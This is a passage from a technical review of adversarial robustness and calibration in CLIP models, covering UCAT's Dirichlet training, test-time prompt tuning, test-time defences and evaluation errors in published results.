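$$\psi(\alpha_0)-\psi(\alpha_y).$$

Consider images that belong to either of two classes with equal probability. The loss is 1.00 for evidence of (1, 1) and 0.72 for (10, 10), and it keeps falling towards 0.69 as the evidence grows. Training on this loss alone therefore pushes the evidence up without limit, even if the model has seen only a handful of such images.

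Designers can add a term to the training loss that penalizes too much evidence. The total evidence then settles where this penalty balances the rest of the loss, so it depends on the penalty's weight. Doubling that weight increases epistemic uncertainty even if the data stay the same.

Lu and colleagues accept that much of this criticism applies to earlier Dirichlet networks, where they consider the size of the evidence largely an artefact of training. They argue that CLIP is different because its pre-training gives similarities a meaningful size. This is plausible for the original model because half of CLIP's objective is to pick an image for each text. But that objective doesn't justify the particular scale, since the added 1 and the choice of 0.07 determine whether the dog's epistemic uncertainty is 0.02 or almost zero.

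Fine-tuning can also remove any meaning that the absolute size of the similarities had. TeCoA's and AGFT's losses do not change when all of an image's similarities shift by the same amount, so they do not constrain the overall level. In Cui and colleagues' measurements on unaltered images, the average largest similarity is 0.292 for the original CLIP, 0.281 for TeCoA and 0.180 for AGFT. By UCAT's formula, the TeCoA model would have about four times as much evidence for its top class as the AGFT model, although it is less accurate.

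The same measurements give little sign that the level reveals an attack. For the four robust models, the largest similarity falls by only 0.002 to 0.003 on attacked images, and the average over all texts rises very slightly. The softplus version of epistemic uncertainty depends on that average, so it would tend to fall a little under attack. These figures are means over many images and may hide larger changes in individual ones. The models also don't include UCAT, whose extra loss term could make its evidence more informative.

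A second, practical reply is that a score can be useful without strictly measuring epistemic uncertainty. If low evidence identifies wrong answers, a system can use it to send those images to a person. Evidence should then be compared with simpler scores that need no Dirichlet distribution, such as the largest similarity, the average similarity and ordinary confidence at a fitted temperature. To justify the added complexity, it would have to detect errors better than these scores on both unaltered and attacked images.

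## Joint training experiments: whether robustness and calibration improve together

UCAT is the most direct attempt so far to give one CLIP model both robust accuracy and reliable uncertainty estimates. Lu and colleagues, who presented it at ICML 2026, published many tables of accuracy but only one chart of expected calibration error (ECE). In the tables, UCAT keeps more of CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images than TeCoA does and is slightly more robust. The chart is harder to interpret because higher robust accuracy alone can lower ECE.

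### Accuracy after light and stronger training

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet for ten epochs. In the light version of the training, PGD took two steps within a budget of 1/255. In the stronger version, it took ten steps within 2/255. They then attacked each model at the budget it had trained for, on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets with one label per image. These are the average accuracies:

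| Method | Light, unaltered | Light, AutoAttack | Stronger, unaltered | Stronger, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 64.45% | 0.51% | 64.45% | 0.07% |
| TeCoA | 43.83% | 28.74% | 36.72% | 19.48% |
| FARE | 53.00% | 2.33% | 21.41% | 12.04% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.72% | 17.88% | 53.44% | 2.06% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.91% | 30.52% | 53.25% | 12.30% |
| UCAT | 54.17% | 30.58% | 45.21% | 20.67% |

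After light training, UCAT has the highest average accuracy of the fine-tuned models on both unaltered and attacked images. Its 0.06-point lead over TGA-ZSR on attacked images is too small to mean anything, especially as the tables don't show the spread between training runs, but TGA-ZSR is four points less accurate on unaltered images. PMG-AFT nearly matches UCAT on unaltered images but is 13 points less accurate under attack.

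Stronger training changes the results on unaltered images, where TGA-ZSR and PMG-AFT are both about eight points more accurate than UCAT. Both are less accurate than UCAT under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have missed most of TGA-ZSR's weakness, since its accuracy was 20.02% under 100 steps of PGD and 12.30% under AutoAttack.

UCAT's advantage over TeCoA is the most consistent result. After stronger training, UCAT leads by 8.5 points on unaltered images and by 1.2 to 1.7 points under each of five attacks (PGD, CW, AutoAttack, CAA and A³). CAA and A³, like AutoAttack, are automated attacks that combine or adapt simpler ones.

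The evaluation used the "rand" version of AutoAttack, which is meant for randomised defences, but these models are deterministic. The full set of four attacks would probably lower all the robust accuracies a little and could easily reverse a lead as small as 0.06 points.

Some baselines also look weak. When Cui and colleagues compared the methods at 2/255 after fine-tuning on ImageNet, FARE and PMG-AFT were both more robust than TeCoA. Here they trail it by 7 and 17 points. They may work poorly with TinyImageNet, or they may have needed different settings. The PMG-AFT paper, which also used TinyImageNet at 1/255, reported only 10.33% for TeCoA under AutoAttack, about a third of TeCoA's score here.

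Several tables give a conflicting AutoAttack average of 5.58% for the original CLIP. This figure matches CLIP's average under A³ at 2/255, and the results for the individual datasets match too, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The mistake makes the original model look about ten times as robust as it is, but it doesn't affect UCAT's own scores.

### Satellite images and tissue slides

UCAT does much worse than its rivals on two of the 16 datasets. These are the results after light training, with the attacked figures again from AutoAttack:

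| Method | EuroSAT, unaltered | EuroSAT, attacked | PCAM, unaltered | PCAM, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 16.13% | 11.42% | 50.11% | 46.79% |
| TGA-ZSR | 19.70% | 11.26% | 49.92% | 48.00% |
| UCAT | 19.29% | 2.26% | 51.20% | 29.51% |

Lu and colleagues attribute this to the images, which are unlike the photographs that make up most of CLIP's pre-training data. If CLIP's predictions on unaltered satellite images contain little reliable information about how the classes relate, UCAT has little useful information to preserve. Their tests of $\tau'$, the temperature in UCAT's Dirichlet formula, fit this explanation. Raising $\tau'$ to 0.07 and beyond increases average accuracy on unaltered images but reduces robustness on EuroSAT and PCAM.

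However, random guessing would score 50% on PCAM, which has two classes, and 10% on EuroSAT, which has ten. TeCoA and TGA-ZSR are close to that level on PCAM even without an attack, and on EuroSAT under attack. Like FARE on PCAM earlier, they may be giving nearly every image the same label. On the other 14 datasets, average accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.7% for UCAT, 30.7% for TGA-ZSR and 28.7% for TeCoA. The average over all 16 datasets hides UCAT's lead of about two points over TGA-ZSR.

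For calibration, though, UCAT's result on PCAM is a real failure. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 50%. UCAT's accuracy under attack is 29.51%, so its mean confidence must exceed its accuracy by at least 20 points, which makes its ECE at least 0.20. The minimum for TeCoA is 0.03. After stronger training, the minimums are 0.17 for UCAT and 0.01 for TeCoA. Temperature scaling cannot bring UCAT below its minimum, because it cannot lower a two-class model's confidence below 50%.

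### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Lu and colleagues also repeated the light training on full ImageNet and tested the models on 15 datasets, leaving out TinyImageNet. Judging by CLIP's scores elsewhere, their table has the PGD and AutoAttack labels the wrong way round. With the labels exchanged, the averages are:

| Method | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 56.14% | 38.59% | 37.94% |
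| FARE | 62.75% | 37.53% | 36.73% |
| UCAT | 60.47% | 39.68% | 38.15% |

The larger dataset helps every method, but it helps UCAT less than the other methods. With it, UCAT's lead over TeCoA in robust accuracy is 1.09 points under PGD and 0.21 under AutoAttack, and its lead on unaltered images shrinks from ten points to four. On CIFAR-10, UCAT is nine points less accurate than TeCoA under AutoAttack (49.00% against 58.27%), while on Oxford Pets it is five points more accurate.

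Even UCAT's 0.21-point lead over TeCoA under AutoAttack is uncertain. TeCoA's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rises from 41.88% under PGD to 48.51% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is the stronger test and lowers TeCoA's score on nearly every other dataset. One of the two figures is probably wrong, and correcting it would change TeCoA's average by more than that lead.

FARE's advantage on unaltered images also comes largely from one implausible number. Its ImageNet score is listed as 85.01%, identical to its Caltech101 score in the next column. The original CLIP scores 59.15% on ImageNet, and FARE, which trains without labels, has no obvious way to improve on that by 26 points. If FARE's ImageNet score were also 59.15%, its average would be about 61.0%, only half a point above UCAT's, while UCAT would still be 1.4 points more robust.

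### Which part of the loss does the work

UCAT adds one term to TeCoA's cross-entropy loss, so removing that term gives back TeCoA. Lu and colleagues compared three versions of the loss on the 16 datasets:

| Loss | Unaltered | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy alone | 43.83% | 29.86% | 29.25% | 28.74% |
| With softmax matching | 45.05% | 29.98% | 29.28% | 28.80% |
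| With Dirichlet matching | 54.17% | 32.20% | 31.41% | 30.58% |

The Dirichlet term adds 10.3 points of accuracy on unaltered images and 1.8 points under AutoAttack, so it mainly limits how much adversarial fine-tuning reduces ordinary accuracy. TRADES, a general adversarial training method that balances accuracy on unaltered images against consistency under attack, also falls short of UCAT mainly on unaltered images. When applied to CLIP, it averaged 38.71% on unaltered images, 15 points below UCAT, and 28.33% under AutoAttack, two points below.

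None of the ablations includes ECE or AUROC. If UCAT is better calibrated than TeCoA, the Dirichlet term must be responsible, since nothing else differs between them. It could work by preserving the size of the evidence, as intended, or simply by making the similarities less spread out. Measuring ECE for softmax matching would be an easy first step towards finding out which.

Accuracy on unaltered images depends heavily on $\tau'$. It is 44% to 47% for values from 0.01 to 0.05, 54.17% at 0.07, and about 55% at 0.09 and 0.10. Lu and colleagues justify 0.07 as a common choice in contrastive learning, but they also call it the best setting on average across the 16 test datasets. They evaluated the weight of the Dirichlet term on the same datasets. If those results influenced the choice of settings, the reported averages are slightly too favourable to UCAT, and the baselines may not have had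 the same advantage.

UCAT also improved the robustness of SLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16, two models whose AutoAttack accuracy was near zero before fine-tuning. For SLIP, a relative of CLIP that also learns from images without captions, robust accuracy rose to 20.40%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 46.03% to 38.37%. After fine-tuning, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 52.91% on unaltered images and 30.54% under attack. These ViT-B/16 averages are too low because they include an accuracy of about 0.06% on unaltered ImageNet images. The original ViT-B/16 also scores only 0.07% there, which is below chance, so the class labels must have been out of order. Without ImageNet, the fine-tuned model's averages are 56.4% on unaltered images and 32.6% under attack.

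### Photographs with several correct labels

Most of these datasets have one correct answer per image, so they are a poor test of whether a model preserves real ambiguity. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, a good model should rank both "dog" and "sofa" highly. Lu and colleagues therefore used MS-COCO, whose everyday scenes each contain several labelled objects, to test the models from the stronger training. They attacked the images with 100 steps of CW and looked at each model's top three and top five labels.

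Precision is the share of those labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that appear among them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Mean average precision (mAP) summarises a complete ranking instead of only its top.

| Method | F1, top three | F1, top five | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 25.52 | 25.42 | 17.72 |
| TeCoA | 30.60 | 28.59 | 37.32 |
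| FARE | 33.86 | 32.84 | 29.18 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.72 | 32.04 | 29.75 |
| TGA-ZSR | 33.36 | 31.00 | 38.23 |
| UCAT | 37.04 | 35.67 | 37.60 |

The first row corrects an error in the published table, which gives CLIP an impossible F1 for the top three labels, higher than both its precision and its recall. Moving the row's first number to the end makes all the figures consistent.

UCAT leads by about three points on both F1 scores, which supports the claim that it keeps more of the relations between classes. It comes slightly behind TGA-ZSR on mAP. Lu and colleagues discount mAP because irrelevant categories with low probabilities can distort it. But mAP is usually computed by ranking all the images by their score for one category at a time, so it depends on comparing scores between images. The overall size of the evidence should help with that comparison, so one might have expected UCAT to do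 best on mAP.

The MS-COCO results do not measure calibration, because F1 and mAP use only the order of the scores and would be the same for a model with 99% confidence and one with 40%. There are also no results on unaltered MS-COCO images, so part of UCAT's lead may reflect its ability to recognise several objects without an attack.

### The calibration results

UCAT's ECE and AUROC results appear only in a bubble chart, with no numbers in the accompanying text. Each bubble shows one model's results after the stronger training, averaged over the 16 datasets under AutoAttack at 2/255. The horizontal axis shows ECE and the vertical axis shows robust accuracy. Bubble colour shows the AUROC for aleatoric uncertainty, and bubble size shows the AUROC for epistemic uncertainty. Lu and colleagues report that UCAT has the highest robust accuracy, a lower ECE than the existing methods, and better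 AUROCs.

UCAT would be expected to have a lower ECE even if it did nothing for confidence, because it is right more often under attack. If every model had a mean confidence of 50% under attack, for example, ECE would be at least 0.29 for UCAT, 0.31 for TeCoA, 0.38 for TGA-ZSR and FARE, and 0.48 for PMG-AFT. UCAT's advantage over TGA-ZSR or PMG-AFT in the chart is therefore weak evidence of better calibration. TeCoA is a better comparison because its robust accuracy is only 1.2 points lower than UCAT's. An ECE gap much larger than 0.012 between the two would have to come from their confidence scores.

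UCAT's predictions on unaltered images have higher entropy than the original CLIP's, so UCAT may just be less certain of everything, which could explain such a gap. Temperature scaling could also make TeCoA less certain, but the chart includes no models with a fitted temperature.

The AUROCs are more promising, because a rise in accuracy doesn't automatically improve them, but some are based on very few correct answers. On the FGVC Aircraft dataset, UCAT classifies 0.78% of the attacked images correctly and TeCoA 0.51%, or about 26 and 17 of the 3,333 test images. An average over 16 datasets gives these AUROCs as much weight as those based on thousands of correct answers. The chart also leaves out the AUROC of plain confidence.

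Lu and colleagues give no ECE for unaltered images or for individual datasets, though the minimum of 0.17 for PCAM shows that an average can hide large differences between datasets. They also do not report an attack on the uncertainty itself. AutoAttack judges success only by whether the answer is wrong, regardless of confidence.

### Why equal confidence cannot suit both kinds of image

UCAT trains a model to give an attacked image the same Dirichlet distribution as the unaltered one. How well could such a model be calibrated? Write $a$ and $a'$ for its accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, and $c$ and $c'$ for its mean confidence on them. ECE is at least the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so

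$$\mathrm{ECE} + \mathrm{ECE}' \;\ge\; |a-c| + |a'-c'| \;\ge\; \bigl|(a-a')-(c-c')\bigr|.$$

If mean confidence is the same on both kinds of image, $c-c'$ is zero and the two ECEs add up to at least the loss of accuracy. For UCAT, this loss is 54.17% − 30.58% after light training and 45.21% − 20.67% after stronger training, or about 0.24 in each case, so at least one of the two ECEs must be about 0.12 or more. This bound also applies to averages over datasets, and it holds at any temperature that keeps mean confidence equal on the two kinds of image.

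A perfect match would avoid this limit, because every attacked image would also keep its label. In practice, the answer changes from right to wrong on about 24% of the images, and matching the original's confidence on those images only makes the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

The inequality also implies that, for both ECEs to be 0.05 or less after the stronger training, mean confidence must be at least 14.5 points lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The confidence of the robust models in Cui and colleagues' AGFT paper drops much less than this. TeCoA's mean confidence fell by 3.5 points under attack, while its accuracy fell by 18.4. If both figures cover the same images, its two ECEs add up to at least 0.149.

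Some evidence suggests that UCAT does better than its training target implies. Lu and colleagues found that its entropy is higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones, whereas the original CLIP's entropy usually falls under attack. UCAT's uncertainty therefore rises under attack, as it should, but judging whether it rises enough would require its mean confidence, which they do not report for either kind of image.

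A small loss of accuracy under attack makes the limit easier to satisfy, but it is not always a good sign. After light training, TeCoA loses only 15 points, mainly because its accuracy is lower before the attack.

### Later work on both properties

No other team appears to have replicated UCAT's calibration results. The closest later test uses ordinary image classifiers. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods using the same network designs, image augmentations and attacks. It allowed each classifier to decline to answer, and used entropy to decide which answers to reject.

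Their main measure is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AU-GRC). It is the share of all images that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible rejection threshold, so lower is better. If $a$ is accuracy and $A$ is the AUROC for error detection, this works out as

$$\text{AU-GRC} = a(1-a)(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Suppose a new training method raises robust accuracy from 50% to 55% but lowers AUROC from 80% to 70%. AU-GRC goes from 0.175 to 0.176, so a system that rejects its least certain answers does not benefit from the five extra points of accuracy.

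Sournac and colleagues found that this trade-off is common. Several methods improved robust accuracy but ranked answers by uncertainty less accurately, so the system accepted more of its errors. This is evidence against the idea that robustness makes uncertainty estimates reliable, at least for classifiers with a fixed list of classes.

Like UCAT, their own method, EV-AT, represents each prediction as a Dirichlet distribution and penalises differences between the distributions for the unaltered and attacked images. However, its training attacks seek the image change that most distorts the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, $\log\alpha_k$, rather than one that produces a wrong label. The model therefore trains against attacks on its uncertainty as well as on its answers.

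The choice of logarithms matters because limiting the change in $\log\alpha_k$ also limits the change in the total evidence and the class probabilities. By a short lemma, if an attack changes every $\log\alpha_k$ by at most $\rho$, the total evidence changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ and each class probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$.

UCAT defines $\log\alpha_k$ as the similarity plus one, divided by $\tau'$, so the lemma applies to CLIP directly. At a temperature of 0.07, an attack that shifts similarities by up to 0.05 gives a $\rho$ of 0.71, and class probabilities can change by a factor of about four. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, $\rho$ is 5 and the factor is about 22,000. The guarantee is useful for CLIP only if training keeps the shifts very small or the temperature is much higher than usual.

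On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network, EV-AT achieved a better combination of accuracy and AU-GRC than earlier methods, averaged over unaltered images and AutoAttack and across four kinds of image augmentation. This is good evidence that one training method can improve both robustness and uncertainty estimates. It does not establish the same for CLIP, which must also work on classes and kinds of image that its fine-tuning never included. UCAT's problems on PCAM and EuroSAT arose on such images.

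In *Text as Partial Constraint*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) approach confidence through the text. Captions leave things out, so two correct captions of one photograph may have different embeddings. Their method, TPC, trains image embeddings to match what several captions have in common, and raises the temperature for images whose captions disagree. They report accuracies of 81.42% on unaltered ImageNet images and 64.05% on attacked ones. On a set of 14 datasets, the corresponding figures are 76.19% and 52.03%. These results are not comparable with UCAT's, because TPC also trains the text encoder and learns from images with several captions each.

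TPC's evaluation uses ECE and NLL to test for overconfidence when the text is vague. At inference, the model computes the temperature from the text alone, so an attack on the image cannot change it. Confidence therefore falls under attack only if the similarities themselves move closer together.

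## Methods applied at test time: prompt tuning, defences and prediction sets

Unlike fine-tuning, test-time methods leave CLIP's weights unchanged and do extra computation on each image as it arrives, without knowing its label. Some tune the prompt to raise accuracy on ordinary images, which tends to worsen calibration. Others try to undo an attack, and their published accuracies are far higher than those of fine-tuned models, partly because they are tested against weaker attacks.

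### Prompt tuning by lowering entropy

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) treats the numbers that represent the words "a photo of a" as adjustable. For each test image it makes randomly altered copies, 64 views in the usual set-up, and keeps the 10% on which CLIP's predictions have the lowest entropy. It averages the class probabilities over this selected set of views, $S$, and takes one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of the average:

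$$L_{\text{TPT}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p_k(x_i).$$

CLIP then classifies the original image with the new prompt. The prompt returns to its starting point before the next image.

Nothing in this loss depends on the correct class. For a single view with entropy $H$, the loss changes with the logit $z_k$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H),$$

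so lowering entropy means raising the logit of every class whose probability is above $e^{-H}$. Confidence is never below $e^{-H}$, so unless all the classes are tied, the leading class always gains. Take an image to which CLIP gives 73% dog and 27% wolf. Its entropy is 0.58 and $e^{-H}$ is 0.56, so the step favours dog, and it would do the same if the photograph showed a wolf. TPT can only move the logits through a prompt that all the classes share, but the pressure is in the same direction.

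In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that tuning reduced entropy by an average of 0.50 for images that the tuned model got right and 0.44 for those it got wrong. On DTD, a set of textures in 47 classes, wrong answers had a mean confidence of 61% after tuning.

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* separates the effect of TPT's changes in confidence from the effect of its changes in answers. The experiment kept TPT's answers but gave each one zero-shot CLIP's confidence on the same image. This removed much of the calibration error that TPT adds, so inflated confidence causes much of that error.

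### Spreading the class texts apart

C-TPT and O-TPT keep the entropy loss and add a second term. Among prompts of similar accuracy, the better calibrated ones tend to produce class texts whose embeddings lie further apart, so both methods push them apart during tuning. C-TPT rewards distance from the average text embedding $\bar t$, and O-TPT penalises similarity between every pair of texts:

$$L_{\text{C-TPT}} = L_{\text{TPT}} - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k}\|t_k-\bar t\|_2, \qquad L_{\text{O-TPT}} = L_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}(t_i\cdot t_j)^2.$$

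O-TPT is designed to make text embeddings orthogonal to one another. Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025) point out in *A-TPT* that 1,000 embeddings cannot all be orthogonal in a 512-dimensional space. A-TPT therefore widens the angle between each embedding and its nearest neighbour.

In *SoC*, Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) object that O-TPT pushes hardest to separate the most similar pairs of classes, which may be similar for good reason. EuroSAT, for example, has both "annual crop land" and "permanent crop land". SoC penalises a pair with similarity $s$ by $s^2/2$ up to a threshold $\delta$ and by $\delta(s-\delta/2)$ beyond it, so the push stops growing once $s$ reaches $\delta$.

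It isn't obvious why spreading the texts should lower confidence. An image's similarities to two texts can differ by at most the distance between the texts, so moving them apart allows higher confidence. Fillioux and colleagues make a related argument against O-TPT, using a theorem in which the minimum confidence rises as the texts separate. The theorem as printed covers every possible image, but it fails for an image equally similar to all $K$ texts, which has a confidence of $1/K$ wherever the texts are. It holds for an image whose embedding coincides with that of a text (a similarity of 1), but CLIP's matching pairs have a similarity of only about 0.3.

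Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, explain the effect of the spreading term differently. Tuning restarts from the same prompt for each image, and the term depends only on the prompt and the class names, so its gradient is the same for every image. With one plain gradient step, the term therefore shifts the starting prompt by a fixed amount. They argue that this shift moves the prompt to regions where the loss is flatter, and they found that flatter regions went with lower ECE. Their method searches in advance for a starting prompt in a flatter region. Its average ECE on ten datasets is 4.13%, compared with 4.67% for zero-shot CLIP.

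These methods use the AdamW optimiser, whose first step changes every number in the prompt by roughly the same amount, with the gradient setting only the direction of each change. A heavily weighted spreading term could then determine most of the directions by itself. Every image would get nearly the same prompt, and TPT would have little effect on confidence or accuracy. I know of no direct test of this, but it fits the results below.

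### Few of these methods beat plain CLIP on calibration

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* compared the methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. The table gives averages over 11 datasets and over four ImageNet variants (ImageNet-A, -V2, -R and -Sketch). CoTS and E-CoTS are the paper's own methods.

| Method | Accuracy, 11 datasets | ECE, 11 datasets | Accuracy, variants | ECE, variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
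| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |
| C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23% | 59.25% | 6.67% |
| O-TPT | 64.05% | 4.77% | 57.51% | 4.97% |
| A-TPT | 64.12% | 4.33% | 58.20% | 4.34% |
| SoC | 63.95% | 4.31% | 58.12% | 4.87% |
| CoTS | 65.19% | 4.28% | 60.74% | 5.30% |
| E-CoTS | 65.22% | 4.31% | 62.95% | 5.38% |

TPT raises accuracy on the 11 datasets by 1.2 points over zero-shot CLIP but multiplies the expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.6. The four spreading methods remove most of the added error, but they also lose most of the accuracy gain. SoC has the same accuracy as zero-shot CLIP and almost the same ECE. A-TPT on the ImageNet variants is the only case where calibration improves on zero-shot CLIP by more than a small fraction of a point.

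The older methods compare less favourably with the larger ViT-L/14. Fillioux and colleagues report an average ECE of 5.1% for zero-shot CLIP, 14.9% for TPT, 10.0% for C-TPT, 7.7% for O-TPT and 5.4% for SoC. However, SoC was 1.2 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP.

A-TPT's calibration results differ depending on who ran it. Ahamed and colleagues report an average ECE of 2.61% on the same 11 datasets, well below that of zero-shot CLIP. In the table above, the average is 4.33%, and the error is higher on all 11 datasets. The weight on the spreading term may explain some of the difference.

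CoTS leaves TPT's answers alone and corrects the confidence afterwards. For each image it fits a temperature $T$ that brings TPT's confidence, $c_{\text{TPT}}$, as close as possible to zero-shot CLIP's confidence, $c_0$, on the selected altered views:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\bigl(c_{\text{TPT}}(x_i;T)-c_0(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

CoTS needs no labels and keeps all of TPT's accuracy. E-CoTS also averages the predictions over the views, which adds another 2.2 points on the ImageNet variants. However, CoTS is unlikely to calibrate much better than zero-shot CLIP, because its target is zero-shot CLIP's confidence.

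Choi and colleagues replace the entropy loss. They average the predictions from the altered views into a target, $p_{\text{aug}}$, and minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{aug}}\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ is the prediction for the original image. The loss is zero when the two predictions match, even if both are uncertain. Before averaging, they give each view its own temperature, which ranges from 10 at zero confidence to 0.1 at complete confidence. By their formula, views above about 91% confidence become sharper and the rest become softer.

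On ten datasets this gave an accuracy of 65.71% and an ECE of 3.65%, compared with 63.41% and 4.67% for zero-shot CLIP. On the four ImageNet variants, ECE was 3.55% against 5.04%. Entropy rose by 0.14 on misclassified images, whereas TPT had lowered it. These results are the best evidence that tuning a prompt at test time can improve accuracy and calibration together, although the paper's ablation gives a slightly lower accuracy of 65.37%.

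Those results are for unattacked images. Under attack, CoTS would reproduce zero-shot CLIP's overconfidence, and a wrong answer that stays above 91% confidence across the altered views would receive even higher confidence.

### Defences that repair the image or the prompt

R-TPT adapts prompt tuning to attacked images. The entropy that TPT minimises has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}H(p_i) + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

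The left-hand sum is the entropy of the individual views' predictions, and the right-hand sum is the disagreement between them. R-TPT minimises only the left-hand sum, so it doesn't force a view that escaped the attack to agree with one that didn't. It then combines the views' predictions, giving more weight to those that seem reliable.

Test-time counterattack (TTC) changes the pixels again. It relies on the finding that weak random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image unusually little. When an image's embedding moves this little, TTC runs a few steps of PGD to push the embedding away from where the attack left it.

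*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML 2026, introduces Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC), which starts with a short counterattack of this kind. SCC then averages the predictions over slightly altered views to get a provisional answer. It changes the pixels again to pull the image towards the text of that answer and away from that of its closest rival. The final prediction averages the logits over a flipped and a noisy view.

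They compared the defences with fine-tuned models on 16 datasets, using a ViT-B/32 and 10 steps of PGD at 1/255:

| Method | Where it acts | Unaltered | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | – | 61.51% | 2.70% |
| TeCoA | fine-tuning | 40.25% | 26.54% |
| PMG-AFT | fine-tuning | 42.30% | 28.76% |
| FARE | fine-tuning | 51.02% | 20.00% |
| TTC | test time | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| SCC | test time | 60.21% | 51.68% |

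With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy on attacked images fell to 20.63% for TTC and 27.88% for SCC. R-TPT was compared with them only on DTD, where it scored 32.8%, between TTC (27.4%) and SCC (34.6%). It took 0.37 seconds per image, about 30 times as long as either.

A defence can also do harm when an image has not been attacked. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that under strong noise, attacked images move much more than unaltered ones, the reverse of the pattern TTC relies on. They used this difference to turn a defence on only when an image looks attacked. On eight datasets, this raised the mean of accuracy on unaltered and attacked images from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.8% to 73.2% for R-TPT.

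### Why the accuracies are not comparable with fine-tuning

In the table, SCC is nearly twice as robust as any fine-tuned model and loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images, but the robustness figures for the two kinds of method come from different attacks. PGD follows a fine-tuned model's own gradients, but for TTC and SCC it follows those of plain CLIP and does not account for the repair that comes afterwards. TeCoA's 26.54% is therefore accuracy on images designed to fool TeCoA, whereas SCC's 51.68% is accuracy on images designed to fool a model without SCC. Accuracy is usually lower when an attacker knows about the defence and targets the whole system.

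*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of the repair to each image. On 12 datasets, the defence scored 58.47% at an attack budget of 1/255 but 61.04% at 4/255, which they attribute to weak attacks being harder to detect. But every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so an attacker targeting the defended system could always do at least as well with the larger budget.

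The same paper identifies a scoring error that further inflates some results. Evaluations often attack every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassifies. PGD uses the correct label to choose the direction of its perturbation, so it moves even these images away from their correct class. A defence that reverses the perturbation and overshoots can then move them into the correct class for the first time. The benchmark counts these images as successes for the defence, even though the correction relied on label information from the attack.

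Malik and colleagues demonstrated this on two defences that move an image's embedding towards an average over noisy copies. With aggressive settings, measured accuracy under attack reached 85.3% at 16/255, higher than CLIP's 66.5% on the unaltered images. When they applied the same correction to misclassified images without attacking them first, almost none were then classified correctly. At the published settings of one of the defences, DefendCLIP, measured accuracy was inflated by 3.7 points at 1/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. They propose attacking only the images that CLIP classifies correctly.

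SCC's results on PCAM, which has two classes, are a likely case. SCC scored 54.41% on unaltered images and 69.99% on attacked ones. Plain CLIP classified only 0.08% of the attacked images correctly, so a defence that swapped CLIP's two answers would have scored 99.92%. Leaving out PCAM lowers SCC's average only to 50.5%, but the same error could be raising its scores on other datasets without pushing them above its accuracy on unaltered images.

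### Confidence after a defence

The main comparisons for SCC and ReACT-CLIP report accuracy, not ECE. Liu and colleagues plot the confidence of SCC's provisional answers on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The distribution moves closer to that of unaltered images, which they interpret as better calibration. But SCC's accuracy is 82.24% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 59.18% on attacked ones. If its mean confidence were the same on both, the two ECEs would add up to at least 0.23, by the same inequality as for UCAT.

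R-TPT has a more specific risk, because it keeps the part of TPT's loss that raises confidence. On an attacked image, the prediction for each view may become more confident in a wrong class. Averaging lowers this confidence when the views' predictions disagree, since two near-certain predictions of different classes average to about 50% for each class. Overconfidence is therefore most likely when the attack still works in most of the views. Measuring ECE before and after averaging would show which effect is stronger.

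The switches that detect attacks might be more useful for calibration than the repairs. ReACT-CLIP's switch combines the response to noise with the change in class probabilities under mild alterations. Among images that CLIP originally got right, the switch left 95.44% of the unattacked ones alone and detected 93.24% of those attacked at 1/255. A system could lower its confidence on the images the switch detects, or send them to a person. The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the switch.

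### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Split conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of one class with a confidence. It works with any classifier, calibrated or not, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct class. The user needs $n$ labelled images from the task. Each gets a score, which in the simplest version is one minus the probability that CLIP gives to the correct class. To miss the correct class at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, the user takes as the threshold $q$ the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The set for a new image is

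$$C(x) = \{k : 1-p_k(x)\le q\}.$$

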